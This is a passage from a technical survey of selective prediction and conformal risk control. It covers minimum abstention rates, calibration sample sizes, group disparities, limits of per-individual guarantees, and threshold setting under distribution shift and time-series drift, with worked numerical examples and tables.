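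Losses with no natural maximum, such as the squared errors in the hospital task, must be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a few very long stays can determine the scale. If the tolerable average error is only 1% of the maximum, then with 1,000 calibration cases the allowance for the unknown loss uses up about a tenth of the marginal risk budget.

### Choosing the target after seeing the batch

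SCoRE's cut-off depends on the target α, so the user must fix α before looking at the data. A laboratory with room for 50 tests might prefer to see the evidence before deciding how much risk to accept. Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, allow this by using e-values that do not depend on a chosen level.

When the user accepts the top *k* cases, the estimated error share is *m* divided by the product of *k* and the *k*th largest e-value. For the four e-values in the earlier example, this is 33% for one case, 18% for two, 19% for three and 100% for all four. The user may look at these figures before choosing, for instance, to accept three cases at 19%.

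Whatever the choice, the expected ratio of the actual error share to the estimate is at most 1. This also follows from the e-BH proof, which bounds the ratio by the average of *L* · *W* over the batch for every *k* at once. Zhu and Simeone extend the method to graded losses by replacing the error share with the average loss.

Under this guarantee, the false discovery rate can exceed the average estimate. Zhu and Simeone show that the average estimate is approximately an upper bound on the rate, with an error that grows with the variation in the estimates. Suppose the estimate is 10% in half of all batches, where no accepted case is bad, and 50% in the other half, where every accepted case is bad. The ratio of the actual share of bad cases among those accepted to the estimate is 0 in the first half and 2 in the second, so it averages 1, as the guarantee allows. The average estimate is 30%,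 but the false discovery rate is 50%.

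## How much must a system abstain to meet its target?

A system that abstains on every input meets any risk target, so a guarantee is useful only if the system still answers enough inputs. How many it can answer depends on the model's error rate, the quality of the score and the amount of calibration data. The error rate alone sets a minimum abstention rate, whatever the score or method.

### The minimum abstention rate

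Let μ be the risk when the model answers every input, *M* the largest possible loss and *p* the answer rate. Suppose we record the loss of the model's answer on every input, even where the system abstains. These losses average μ. If the selective risk is at most α, the answered inputs contribute at most α*p* to that average. The refused inputs contribute at most *M*(1 − *p*), because no loss exceeds *M*. Therefore

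μ ≤ α*p* + *M*(1 − *p*),

and solving for the abstention rate gives

1 − *p* ≥ (μ − α) / (*M* − α).

Kotte proves this floor and shows that a perfect score can reach it for some distributions of losses.

A limit on marginal risk gives a lower minimum abstention rate. The answered inputs may then contribute up to α to μ, however few they are, so μ ≤ α + *M*(1 − *p*) and the abstention rate is at least (μ − α) / *M*.

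In the example with 19 answers, μ is 8/19, or 42%, and *M* is 1. With a target of 10%, the system must abstain on at least 36% of inputs to control the selective risk and 32% to control the marginal risk. If the score ranked all 11 correct answers first, the system could accept those and one wrong answer, for an error rate of 8%, but a second wrong answer would raise the rate to 15%. The system would therefore refuse 7 of 19, or 37%, just above the 36% floor for selective risk.

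A smaller maximum loss raises the floor, because each refusal then removes less loss. If μ is 30% and the target is 10%, the selective floor is 22% when the maximum loss is 1 and 50% when it is 0.5.

The designer can estimate μ before choosing a threshold. With 1,000 labelled cases, a 10% target and *M* = 1, Kotte's correction for sampling error lowers the estimated floor by 4.3 percentage points.

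### What the losses force and what a poor score adds

Most systems must abstain more than the floor requires. Kotte attributes part of the excess to the distribution of losses and the rest to the score.

The floor is the abstention rate needed if every refused case has the maximum loss, but there may be too few such cases. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target average loss on answered inputs is 0.25. The floor is one third. Even with every loss known in advance, a system could answer only the half of inputs with losses up to 0.5, which average 0.25. The distribution of losses therefore adds about 17 percentage points of abstention to the floor. This addition is always zero when answers are either right or wrong.

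The remaining abstention depends on how well the score ranks the answers. In the 19-answer example, the third most confident answer is wrong, and every list of top answers that includes it has an error rate above 10%. The system can therefore give only the top two answers and abstains on 89% of the questions, compared with 37% under a perfect ranking. If the score carried no information, a model whose μ exceeds α could never answer under a limit on selective risk.

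No real score ranks perfectly, because some errors can't be predicted from the input. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the accuracy a perfect ranking would achieve at the same answer rate. They trace the gap to ambiguous inputs, models too simple for the task, faulty ranking and small samples. Imperfect training and distribution shift widen it further.

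Making confidence scores match observed accuracy does little to close this gap. If a correction turns every 0.9 into 0.8 and every 0.7 into 0.6, the inputs keep the same order, so the system accepts the same ones at any given answer rate. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed which images ranked highest.

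### A test on 716 configurations

Kotte examined these limits in six open-weight language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using eight datasets and up to six confidence scores. Each of the 716 configurations combines a model, a dataset, a score and a target of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%. With δ at 0.1, the Hoeffding bound certified a threshold in 51 configurations, empirical Bernstein in 72 and the betting test in 80 (11%).

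The table gives the average risk of the five models with up to 14 billion parameters when they answered everything. The last column gives the AUROC of self-consistency, a score that counts how many of ten sampled outputs match the model's main answer. AUROC is the chance that a correct output scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task and dataset | Risk with no abstention (μ) | Selective floor at a 10% target | AUROC of self-consistency |
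|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news (CoNLL) | 36% | 28% | 0.71 |
| Finding names in Wikipedia (Few-NERD) | 54% | 49% | 0.72 |
| Finding names in social media (WNUT) | 48% | 42% | 0.65 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44% | 38% | 0.82 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ Open) | 80% | 78% | 0.81 |
| Multiple choice, sciences (MMLU) | 52% | 46% | 0.60 |
| Multiple choice, humanities (MMLU) | 33% | 26% | 0.67 |
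| Extracting fields as JSON | 3% | 0% | 0.73 |

At a 10% target, JSON extraction passed with little or no abstention, while name finding, question answering and multiple choice almost never passed. Kotte attributes the failures to μ far exceeding α on those three tasks.

A high μ is only part of the reason, because it forces abstention but does not rule out a certificate. Kotte records 35 certified instances in which μ was above the target. Qwen2.5-72B had a μ of 17% on the humanities questions, so it had to refuse at least 8% of them, yet no threshold passed. This model had only scores based on token probabilities, which did barely better than chance on these questions (an AUROC of about 0.53 across models). The dataset was also small, with 400 questions for calibration and testing together. The score hardly matters when μ is below α, but when μ is above α the system needs a score that can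 identify errors and enough cases to show that it does.

A better bound helps much less than a better model or score. In the 51 configurations that passed with all three bounds, average abstention was 7.6% with Hoeffding, 6.9% with Bernstein and 6.2% with betting. Combining several scores raised AUROC by only 0.004 on average and certified no configurations beyond those already certified with a single score.

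Looser targets and larger models helped. At a target of 40%, the best bound certified 28% of configurations for name-finding, 13% for question answering and 19% for multiple choice. The average μ fell from 49% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 36% for the 14-billion-parameter version.

The floor applies to any model, but Kotte's 11% comes from six models that date from 2024 and 2025, the largest of which is small by current standards. Newer models would probably have a lower μ on these tests and pass more often. The JSON tasks also followed templates, which may have made them unusually easy.

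### How many labelled cases a strict target needs

The table gives the smallest calibration sample that each of four rules needs to certify a target when the model makes no mistakes. The two high-probability rules certify it with 95% confidence. The sample size for conformal risk control includes all calibration cases, while the sizes for the other three rules include only the cases that the system accepts.

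| Target | Conformal risk control | LEC | Clopper–Pearson, one threshold | Clopper–Pearson, 315 candidate rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 29 | 84 |
| 5% | 19 | 20 | 59 | 171 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 299 | 871 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 8,744 |

The LEC rule of Wang and colleagues needs at least 1/α accepted cases because it adds one error to the count. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the figure of 2,995 to show that observing no errors in a run of documents does not prove zero risk. The last column follows *ShiftGuard* (2026), an image-classification study that compared 315 rules and divided its 5% chance of failure among them. In one experiment, confidence rules accepted 178 calibration images without an error, just enough to certify a risk of at most 4.8%.

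Errors and abstentions both increase the number of labelled cases needed. To certify a 1% risk with a single threshold, the designer needs 299 accepted cases if none are errors, 473 if one is and 628 if two are. If the system answers only a fifth of inputs, the designer needs about 1,500 labelled inputs to get 299 accepted cases.

Only cases in which the relevant loss can occur count towards the minimum calibration sample size. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applies conformal risk control to screening DNA orders for hazardous sequences. The risk is the share of hazardous sequences that the screen misses, so harmless sequences do not count. With about 55 hazardous calibration sequences, the method cannot certify a miss rate below 1.8%. A target of 0.1% would need 999 such sequences.

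### How an average can hide a failing group

A system with a selective risk of 5% can still have a 32% error rate for one group, if that group receives 10% of the answers and the error rate on the other 90% is 2%.

Stricter thresholds can widen such differences. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested selective classification on five datasets where models tend to learn misleading shortcuts. In chest X-rays, for instance, fluid around the lung often appears with the tube that treats it. A model that looks for the tube may miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

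Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the system answered less. On CelebA, where the model identified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell. The model's mistakes in that group were often confident ones, so a stricter threshold removed correct answers and kept errors. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy improved in every group, but unequally. When the answer rate dropped from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the model to be about equally accurate across groups. This training requires group labels.

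### Why no method can cover every individual

A patient might want a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. For prediction sets, this would mean that the set contains the true value 95% of the time at every possible input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) restates an earlier theorem that rules out any useful guarantee of this kind unless we make assumptions about the data. If the inputs vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must return intervals of infinite average length at almost every input.

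The same reasoning applies to abstention. If a region of inputs is so small that the calibration set almost certainly contains none of them, the calibration data will almost certainly look the same whether the model is always right in that region or always wrong. If the model is always wrong there, a rule that answers in that region has a selective risk of 100% there. To keep the risk within a target below 100% at every input and for every distribution, the rule would have to abstain almost everywhere.

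Barber and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. An easy way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is at most 0.5% ÷ 10%, or 5%. They prove that no method can substantially improve on this kind of construction, and its intervals are usually very wide.

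Estimating an individual's risk is similarly limited. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) considers confidence intervals for the probability that a person with given characteristics has a positive label. Without assumptions, the length of these intervals cannot shrink to zero when inputs vary continuously, however much data there is. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows that when inputs repeat, informative intervals for an average outcome become possible once the sample size reaches about the square root of the effective number of distinct inputs.

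Adapting to each input does not remove these limits. *CAP* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to choose a separate risk level for each input, but its theoretical guarantee applies to the policy's average coverage.

### What guarantees for chosen groups cost

Guarantees are possible for groups defined in advance, provided the collection of groups is simple enough for the sample size. The designer can calibrate non-overlapping groups separately. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute an interval width for each group that contains the new input and use the largest width.

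The main drawback of separate guarantees for each group is that they require more data, since each group needs its own calibration cases. Suppose there are 20 groups, the target error rate is 5% and all the guarantees should hold together with 90% confidence (δ = 0.1). Each group then gets a twentieth of δ and needs 104 accepted cases without an error, or 2,080 in total, compared with 45 for a single overall guarantee. If one group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 10,400 cases to include 104 of its members, so it would be better to sample that group deliberately. Guarantees that hold on average need less data, because conformal risk control can run within each group without dividing δ.

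Real datasets often fall short of these numbers. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) sought a separate guarantee for each type of user request, with α and δ both at 10%. On one dataset, only the largest type passed, with 167 calibration cases and an answer rate of 61%. No type passed on the other dataset, where the largest had 16 cases, fewer than the 22 needed even with no errors. The paper suggests roughly 120 or more cases per type.

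Group guarantees also reduce the number of answers. Salem and colleagues tested them on school science questions with a 10% error target, sorting the questions into three difficulty groups by the model's confidence. The answer rate of Qwen3-4B fell from 85% with a single threshold to 48%, and that of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 70% to 48%. The error rate dropped to about 2%, far below the target, so much of the gain in safety came from answering less. For Qwen3-4B, dividing δ among the groups accounted for about 11 points of the 37-point drop in answer rate.

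With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 11% of trials, although δ was 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but the Clopper–Pearson bound already accounts for sample size. A more likely cause is that their rule tests 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, without correcting for multiple tests. Random error in the measured test risk may also have contributed. The group version uses the same rule, so its stated confidence level does not strictly hold either.

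In *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*, Casacuberta and Kanade (2025) handle overlapping groups by constraining the predictor instead of setting separate thresholds. They require the predictor's probabilities to match observed frequencies overall and its average error to be close to zero within every group. They then use it to build a classifier that is accurate when it answers and, within each group, abstains about as rarely as the best abstaining classifier in a chosen class. Their theory covers binary labels, and training the predictor requires an algorithm that can detect any group where its average error is not close to zero.

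## What happens when deployment data differ from calibration data?

A hospital may calibrate a model on last year's patients and then use it at a new clinic, where the patients are older or the scanner is different. The new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the first step of the conformal risk control proof fails. Whether the designer can restore the guarantee depends on what changed.

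### Kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. A new clinic may see more elderly patients, but a patient with a given scan is as likely to have the disease as before. Under label shift, the label frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. An outbreak makes a disease more common without changing what it looks like on a scan. The relation between input and label can also change, as when a sensor ages and the same reading corresponds to a different concentration of gas.

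Unlabelled deployment data can reveal covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changes, but they may not reveal a change in the relation between input and label.

Suppose a system misreads 2% of printed forms and 20% of handwritten ones, and it answers every form. In the calibration data, 90% of forms are printed, so the risk is 3.8%. In deployment, half are handwritten, so the risk rises to 11%, even though the model and its error rate on each type of form are unchanged.

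### Weighting the calibration cases

The designer can correct for this by letting each calibration case count in proportion to how much more common its kind is in deployment. Write *P* for the calibration distribution, *Q* for the deployment distribution and *w* for the ratio of their probabilities (or densities) at a given case. For any fixed threshold,

E_Q[*L*] = E_P[*w* · *L*],

provided that every kind of case in deployment can also occur in calibration. In the example, a printed form has weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and a handwritten one has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted risk is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20%, which is the correct 11%.

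Under covariate shift, the weight depends only on the input *x*, so the designer can compute it for a new case before knowing the label. Angelopoulos and colleagues then choose the smallest λ for which

(*w*₁*L*₁(λ) + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ(λ) + *w*(*x*)*B*) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ + *w*(*x*)) ≤ α.

When all the weights are equal, the weighted rule is the same as the ordinary rule. Otherwise, the threshold depends on the new input's weight, so it can differ between inputs.

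Only the first step of the proof changes. It pools the new case with *n* independent calibration cases and ignores which one is new. The probability that case *i* is the new one is proportional to its probability under *Q* times the probabilities of all the others under *P*. This product equals *w*ᵢ times a factor that is the same for every *i*. Each case is therefore the new one with probability proportional to its weight, instead of 1/(*n* + 1), and a weighted average replaces the plain one. The remaining steps then show that expected loss under *Q*, again averaged over calibration draws, is at most α.

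Label shift needs a different rule, because the weight of the new case depends on its unknown label. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that if the weights are known and never exceed *W*, the designer can multiply each calibration loss by its weight and run the ordinary rule with the ceiling *B* raised to *WB*. For instance, if a disease rises from 5% to 20% of patients, ill patients have weight 4 and healthy ones 0.84. With 999 calibration cases and losses up to 1, the allowance for the new case rises from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. This rule would work even if the relation between input and label changed, but the designer would have to know exactly how.

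### What large weights cost

The weighted rule still assigns the new case the largest possible loss, but now multiplies that loss by the case's weight. Suppose the maximum loss is 1, and there are 100 calibration cases of weight 1 and a new input of weight 10. The new input alone then contributes 10/110, or 9.1%, to the estimated risk. Under a 10% target, the calibration losses can add up to at most 1, compared with 9.1 for a new input of weight 1. Under a 5% target, the system must abstain however good the model is. It would need at least 190 calibration cases of weight 1 before it could answer, compared with 19 for a new input of weight 1.

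For an abstaining system, Bai and Jin adapt their accept test in the same way. They multiply each loss, including the assumed loss of 1 for the new input, by its case's weight, and replace *n* + 1 with the total weight. If two inputs have the same risk score, the one that was rarer in the calibration data is therefore harder to accept.

Unequal weights also make the estimate of risk noisier. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

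(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise estimate. In the example with forms, 1,000 calibration cases are worth about 360.

This noise matters most to a designer who calibrates once, because the weighted rule's guarantee still holds only on average, as *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a high-probability bound for one calibration set under covariate shift. The bound depends on the sum of squared weights, which also determines the effective sample size.

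Aldirawi and colleagues extend their bound for losses that can rise with caution, which covers a finite list of settings, to distribution shift with known weights of at most *W*. The shift multiplies the main term of the excess by *W*. With 200 settings, 10,000 calibration cases and weights up to 5, that term grows from 1.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The theorem also requires the last setting to have risk below the target by some margin. This would exclude the selective-risk loss, which equals α when the model abstains on everything. But the margin seems unnecessary. If no setting passes, the rule uses the last one, which already meets the target. If one does pass, any excess over the target comes from the difference between its true and measured risk. The result therefore covers selective risk too, but this has little practical value at these sizes because the 9.6 points must still be divided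 by the answer rate.

### Selective risk needs two corrections

A shift changes how often the system answers as well as how often it errs. The selective risk in deployment is

E_P[*w* · *L* · *A*] / E_P[*w* · *A*],

so the weights belong in the denominator too. Suppose that the system answers 90% of printed forms with a 1% error rate, and 30% of handwritten forms with a 10% error rate.

| | Answer rate | Marginal risk | Selective risk |
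|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration mix | 84% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Deployment mix | 60% | 1.95% | 3.25% |
| Only the loss reweighted | 84% | 1.95% | 2.3% |

With a target of 3%, a designer who reweights only the loss would approve a system that exceeds the target. Testing whether E_P[*w* · *A* · (*L* − α)] is at most zero avoids this mistake because it applies the same weight to the loss and to α. If the weights are known and bounded and the draws are independent, this can be tested for a fixed threshold with the empirical Bernstein bound.

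SCoRE, Bai and Jin's method for batches, already takes the answer rate from the deployment batch, so only the losses need weights. In its risk estimate and e-values, weighted losses replace the unweighted ones, and the total weight replaces *n* + 1. If the weights are exact, the limit on batch deployment risk still holds under *Q*.

A designer may also need to guarantee a minimum answer rate in deployment. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study how much data it takes to certify both this minimum and a limit on selective risk. The evidence about risk comes from labelled calibration cases and the evidence about the answer rate comes from unlabelled deployment cases, so extra cases of one kind cannot make up for too few of the other. The amount of data needed grows sharply as the required minimum approaches the highest answer rate that the risk limit allows. In simulations,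 halving the gap between these two rates required about four times as many labelled cases.

### When the weights are unknown

The designer rarely knows *w* and must estimate it, usually by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability *p* of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is *p*/(1 − *p*), up to a constant that cancels in the weighted rule.

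The estimated weights are least reliable where calibration cases are scarce, which is also where they are largest. If the correct *p* is 0.99, the weight should be 99, but a classifier that outputs 0.995 gives 199. *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that the error in the weight can grow without limit even when the error in the classifier's probability is small.

One remedy is to cap the weights. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) builds the cap into the estimation, which makes the weights easier to learn and the resulting thresholds more stable. However, capping biases the risk estimate. In the example, capping the weight of handwritten forms at 3 would lower the estimated risk from 11% to 8.75%.

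Estimating the weights also weakens the guarantee. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, for a fixed threshold, errors in the weights change the estimated risk by at most the largest possible loss times their average absolute error. They leave a finite-sample guarantee for the chosen threshold to later work. Bai and Jin prove that SCoRE meets its targets in the limit of large samples if the estimated weights converge to the true ones.

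SCoRE also controlled both risks in simulations with estimated weights. The drug experiment tested only a mild shift, which made no molecule more than twice as likely to be sampled as another.

Liu and colleagues show that if the designer knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both the selective risk and the answer rate, however large the samples, because the weights may vary too finely between neighbouring inputs for any finite sample to reveal the variation. Certification becomes possible if the designer divides the inputs into groups in advance and the weight is constant within each group. Across 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure issued certificates in 583 with exact weights but in only 8 with weights estimated for each group. None of the certificates was false. When they calibrated on questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, and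 deployed on questions about news articles, the procedure issued no certificates.

### Two chances to be right

The designer can also estimate deployment risk without weights. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) writes this risk as the average of *m*(*x*), the expected loss at input *x*, over unlabelled deployment inputs. The designer can fit *m* to labelled calibration cases. When only some calibration cases have labels, the paper gives each labelled case an extra weight of one over its probability of having a label.

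A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches:

E_Q[*m*(*X*)] + E_P[*w*(*X*) · (*L* − *m*(*X*))].

The second term uses the observed losses to correct the errors of the model *m*. Suppose that *m* predicts an error rate of 10% for handwritten forms, whose true rate is 20%, and predicts the correct rate for printed forms. The first term is then 6%. With correct weights, the second term adds 0.1 × 5 × 10% = 5%, which brings the estimate to the true value of 11%. If *m* is correct, the second term is zero on average whatever the weights. The estimate can fail when both the model and the weights are wrong. With the faulty *m* and all weights set to 1, the estimate is 7% instead of 11%.

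*Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2022) applies double robustness to the coverage of prediction sets. Bai and Jin get a similar property for SCoRE. They use a model to predict each case's loss, then adjust the estimated weights so that the average predicted loss from accepted cases is the same in the weighted calibration data and the deployment batch. In large samples, SCoRE then meets its target if either the weights or the loss model is accurate. This is not a finite-sample guarantee, and it still assumes pure covariate shift.

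### Guarding against a range of shifts

The designer can choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss at most α under many possible shifts, without having to estimate which one will occur. For example, if the expected loss is at most α for printed forms and for handwritten forms separately, it is at most α for any mix of the two. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) generalises this to overlapping groups and to every covariate shift whose weight is a linear function of a chosen set of input features. A shift along a feature outside that set can still push the expected loss above α.

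A change in the relation between input and label has to be handled differently from a change in the inputs alone. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) reweights the data to correct for the change in inputs, then guards against the worst case within a limited change in the relation. Unlabelled data can identify the change in inputs, so the method doesn't have to treat the whole shift as adversarial.

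The most general way to allow for a shift uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the calibration distribution *P* and the deployment distribution *Q* are at most ε apart, the expected value of any loss between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most ε. Ordinary conformal risk control, calibrated to level α on independent draws from *P*, therefore has an expected loss of at most α + ε in deployment. A designer who believes that ε is at most 3% can calibrate to 7% to meet a target of 10%. For a fixed threshold, selective risk can rise by up to ε divided by the deployment answer rate, which is 15 percentage points when ε is 3% and the system answers a fifth of inputs.

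Angelopoulos and colleagues state a looser bound for unweighted conformal risk control:

expected loss ≤ α + *B* · [TV(*Z*₁, *Z*ₙ₊₁) + … + TV(*Z*ₙ, *Z*ₙ₊₁)],

where *Z*ᵢ is the *i*th case and TV is the distance between the distributions of two cases. The distances are added, not averaged, so the bound gets worse as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 calibration cases, each at a distance of 1%, it allows an excess of 10 on a scale that ends at 1. If all the calibration cases come from one distribution, the simpler argument above gives an excess of one percentage point.

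The proof requires independent cases and produces a sum because it replaces every calibration case with one from the deployment distribution. For independent cases with different distributions, a standard argument instead swaps each calibration case with the new one in turn. The excess is then at most 2*B*/(*n* + 1) times the same sum, or about two points in the example. Averaging also lets the designer give more weight to the cases closest to deployment, such as recent ones in a time series.

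Even the best total-variation bound can be very conservative. The two mixes of forms are 40% apart, so the bound allows the risk to rise by 40 percentage points, but the actual rise for a system that answers everything is 7.2 points. We also cannot establish from unlabelled data alone that ε is small, because the relation between input and label may have changed.

### A test on engineering data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis) compared 12 methods on seven datasets under no shift, a "soft" shift and a more severe "hard" shift. The methods produced prediction intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. In the soft shift, the deployment data favoured one end of a physical variable, such as the age of concrete, but still overlapped with the calibration data. In the hard shift,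 five datasets required predictions outside the range of the calibration data, and the other two involved a new engine fault and a sensor's first winter.

Without shift, the four conformal methods had set coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset. Under soft shift, conformalised quantile regression, a standard method, averaged 91%. Under hard shift it averaged 56%, and the 11 methods that always return a finite interval ranged from 40% to 75%. These methods showed no detectable systematic difference in rank.

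The twelfth method was a weighted version of conformalised quantile regression. It returns an infinite interval, which amounts to abstaining, when the new input's weight exceeds 5% of the total. The table shows how often the method abstained and how often its finite intervals contained the true value.

| Dataset | Effective calibration cases, soft shift | Abstained, soft | Abstained, hard | Set coverage when answering, hard |
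|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating of buildings | 12 | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power-plant output | 172 | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 100% | – |
| Ship turbine wear | 130 | 0% | 100% | – |
| Jet-engine life | 203 | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 68% | 95% |

Under soft shift, the method averaged 95% coverage on the points it answered, and it abstained often only when the effective sample size was small. On the six datasets where the researchers knew the true weights, using them raised average abstention from 26% to 28%, so better weights would not have reduced it.

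The first five datasets required extrapolation under hard shift, and the method abstained on 98% of those points on average. Abstaining was right because the calibration data contain nothing like the new inputs. The few answers it gave were not always safe. On concrete, a third of the finite intervals were wrong, although that figure rests on only about eight answers per run. If infinite intervals count as correct, about 99% of the concrete intervals contained the truth, so a guarantee over all inputs can look satisfied despite frequent errors among the finite intervals.

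In the jet-engine and air-quality data, the calibration and deployment inputs overlapped, but the relation between inputs and labels had changed. The weighted method did well on the points it answered, but no theorem guaranteed this, because weights based on inputs cannot correct such a change. With the unweighted method, monthly coverage for the air sensor ranged from 86% to 93% from December to March, compared with 93% to 97% on held-out hours before December. Tests on those earlier months did not reveal the drop.

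Calibration can also fail without any shift in the population. The jet-engine data contain many readings from each engine. When the researchers divided the readings at random between training and calibration, the model had already learned from the engines used to calibrate it. Coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90% for split conformal prediction, while narrower intervals made the predictions look more precise. Assigning whole engines to either training or calibration avoided the problem.

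## How can a threshold be set when a time series drifts?

The reweighted rules in the previous section correct for a single shift between two fixed distributions, and the designer has to know or estimate that shift. In a time series, the distribution can shift at every step. Nobody can specify in advance how electricity use or share prices will drift, so the designer needs weights that do not depend on knowing the shift.

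### Why neighbouring observations are not exchangeable

A time series can violate exchangeability even if its distribution never changes. Suppose the correlation between temperatures is 0.8 for consecutive days and 0.1 for days ten days apart. These temperatures are not exchangeable, because exchangeable data have the same correlation between every pair of days. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) describes how this dependence can make calibration misleading. If the calibration cases come from a mild spell and the first test day follows a sudden heat spike, that day will probably be hot too, and the model's error will be larger than expected from the calibration errors.

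Dependence of this kind does little harm if the series is stationary, meaning that its distribution stays the same over time, and if the dependence weakens quickly as observations get further apart. Stocker and colleagues show that ordinary split conformal prediction then comes close to its nominal set coverage, because mild and hot spells average out over a long calibration period. Drift is harder to handle, since last year's errors may come from conditions that no longer exist.

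### Giving recent cases more weight

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal risk control to such data. They built on a method for prediction sets that Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) had introduced in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. The designer gives each calibration case a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 without looking at the data, for instance a higher weight for more recent cases. The new case gets a weight of 1. As in the rule for covariate shift, the designer then takes the smallest λ for which

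(*w*₁*L*₁(λ) + … + *w*ₙ*L*ₙ(λ) + *B*) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ + 1) ≤ α.

If the loss never rises with λ and always lies between *A* and *B* (here *A* is the lowest possible loss, not the decision to answer), then

expected loss ≤ α + (*B* − *A*) · Σ *w̃*ᵢ · TV(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ).

*Z* is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and *Z*ⁱ is the same sequence with case *i* and the new case swapped. TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of these two sequences, and *w̃*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ divided by the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new case. For an abstaining system, the bound applies to the marginal risk and, like the original guarantee, holds on average over calibration draws.

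If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change their distribution, so the extra term is zero. Weighting recent cases more heavily therefore preserves the original guarantee when there is no drift.

### The proof by swapping

The proof again compares λ̂ with the threshold λ*, which is now defined by the weighted average of all *n* + 1 losses instead of the plain average. It swaps the new case with the case at a random position in the sequence, chosen with probability equal to that position's share of the total weight.

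1. The deployed threshold λ̂ is at least as cautious as the λ* of the swapped sequence, whichever position we picked. The rule for λ̂ gives the new case the largest possible loss and the largest weight, so no swap can make the weighted average higher than the rule assumes.
2. Because the loss is monotone, the new case's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at that λ*. In the swapped sequence, the new case sits in the randomly chosen position.
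3. Now replace each swapped sequence with the original one. For position *i*, this changes the expected loss by at most (*B* − *A*) · TV(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ). In the original sequence, the weighted average loss at λ* is at most α by definition.

The whole extra term comes from the third step. This step compares sequences that differ by one swap, which requires much less than exchangeability. Barber and colleagues give an example in which the chance of a positive label alternates between, say, 49% and 51%. A long record would almost certainly reveal the alternation, but a single swap is barely detectable, and unweighted conformal prediction loses at most 4 percentage points of coverage.

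Strong dependence can still make the bound useless, because swapping a January day with a July day noticeably changes the temperature series. But the third step only requires the losses, not the full data, to look similar after a swap. If the model accounts for the season and its remaining errors are nearly independent, the extra term can be small even though the temperatures are far from exchangeable.

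### How quickly to forget

A common choice is to multiply a case's weight by 0.99 for each step of its age. An error from 69 steps ago then counts about half as much as a new one, and an error from 230 steps ago about a tenth as much. Over a long record, the weights add up to about 100, including the new case. With *B* = 1, the allowance for the unknown loss is therefore about 1/100, and adding older data barely reduces it further. The effective sample size, calculated with the formula from the previous section, is about 199.

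For independent cases, Barber and colleagues prove that TV(*Z*, *Z*ⁱ) is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case *i* and the new case. If losses are between 0 and 1 and the distribution moves by at most ε per step, the excess risk is at most about 198ε. Other rates of forgetting give the following figures for a long record.

| Weight multiplied each step by | Allowance for the new case | Effective sample size | Largest excess from drift |
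|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 39 | 38ε |
| 0.99 | 1% | 199 | 198ε |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,999 | 1,998ε |

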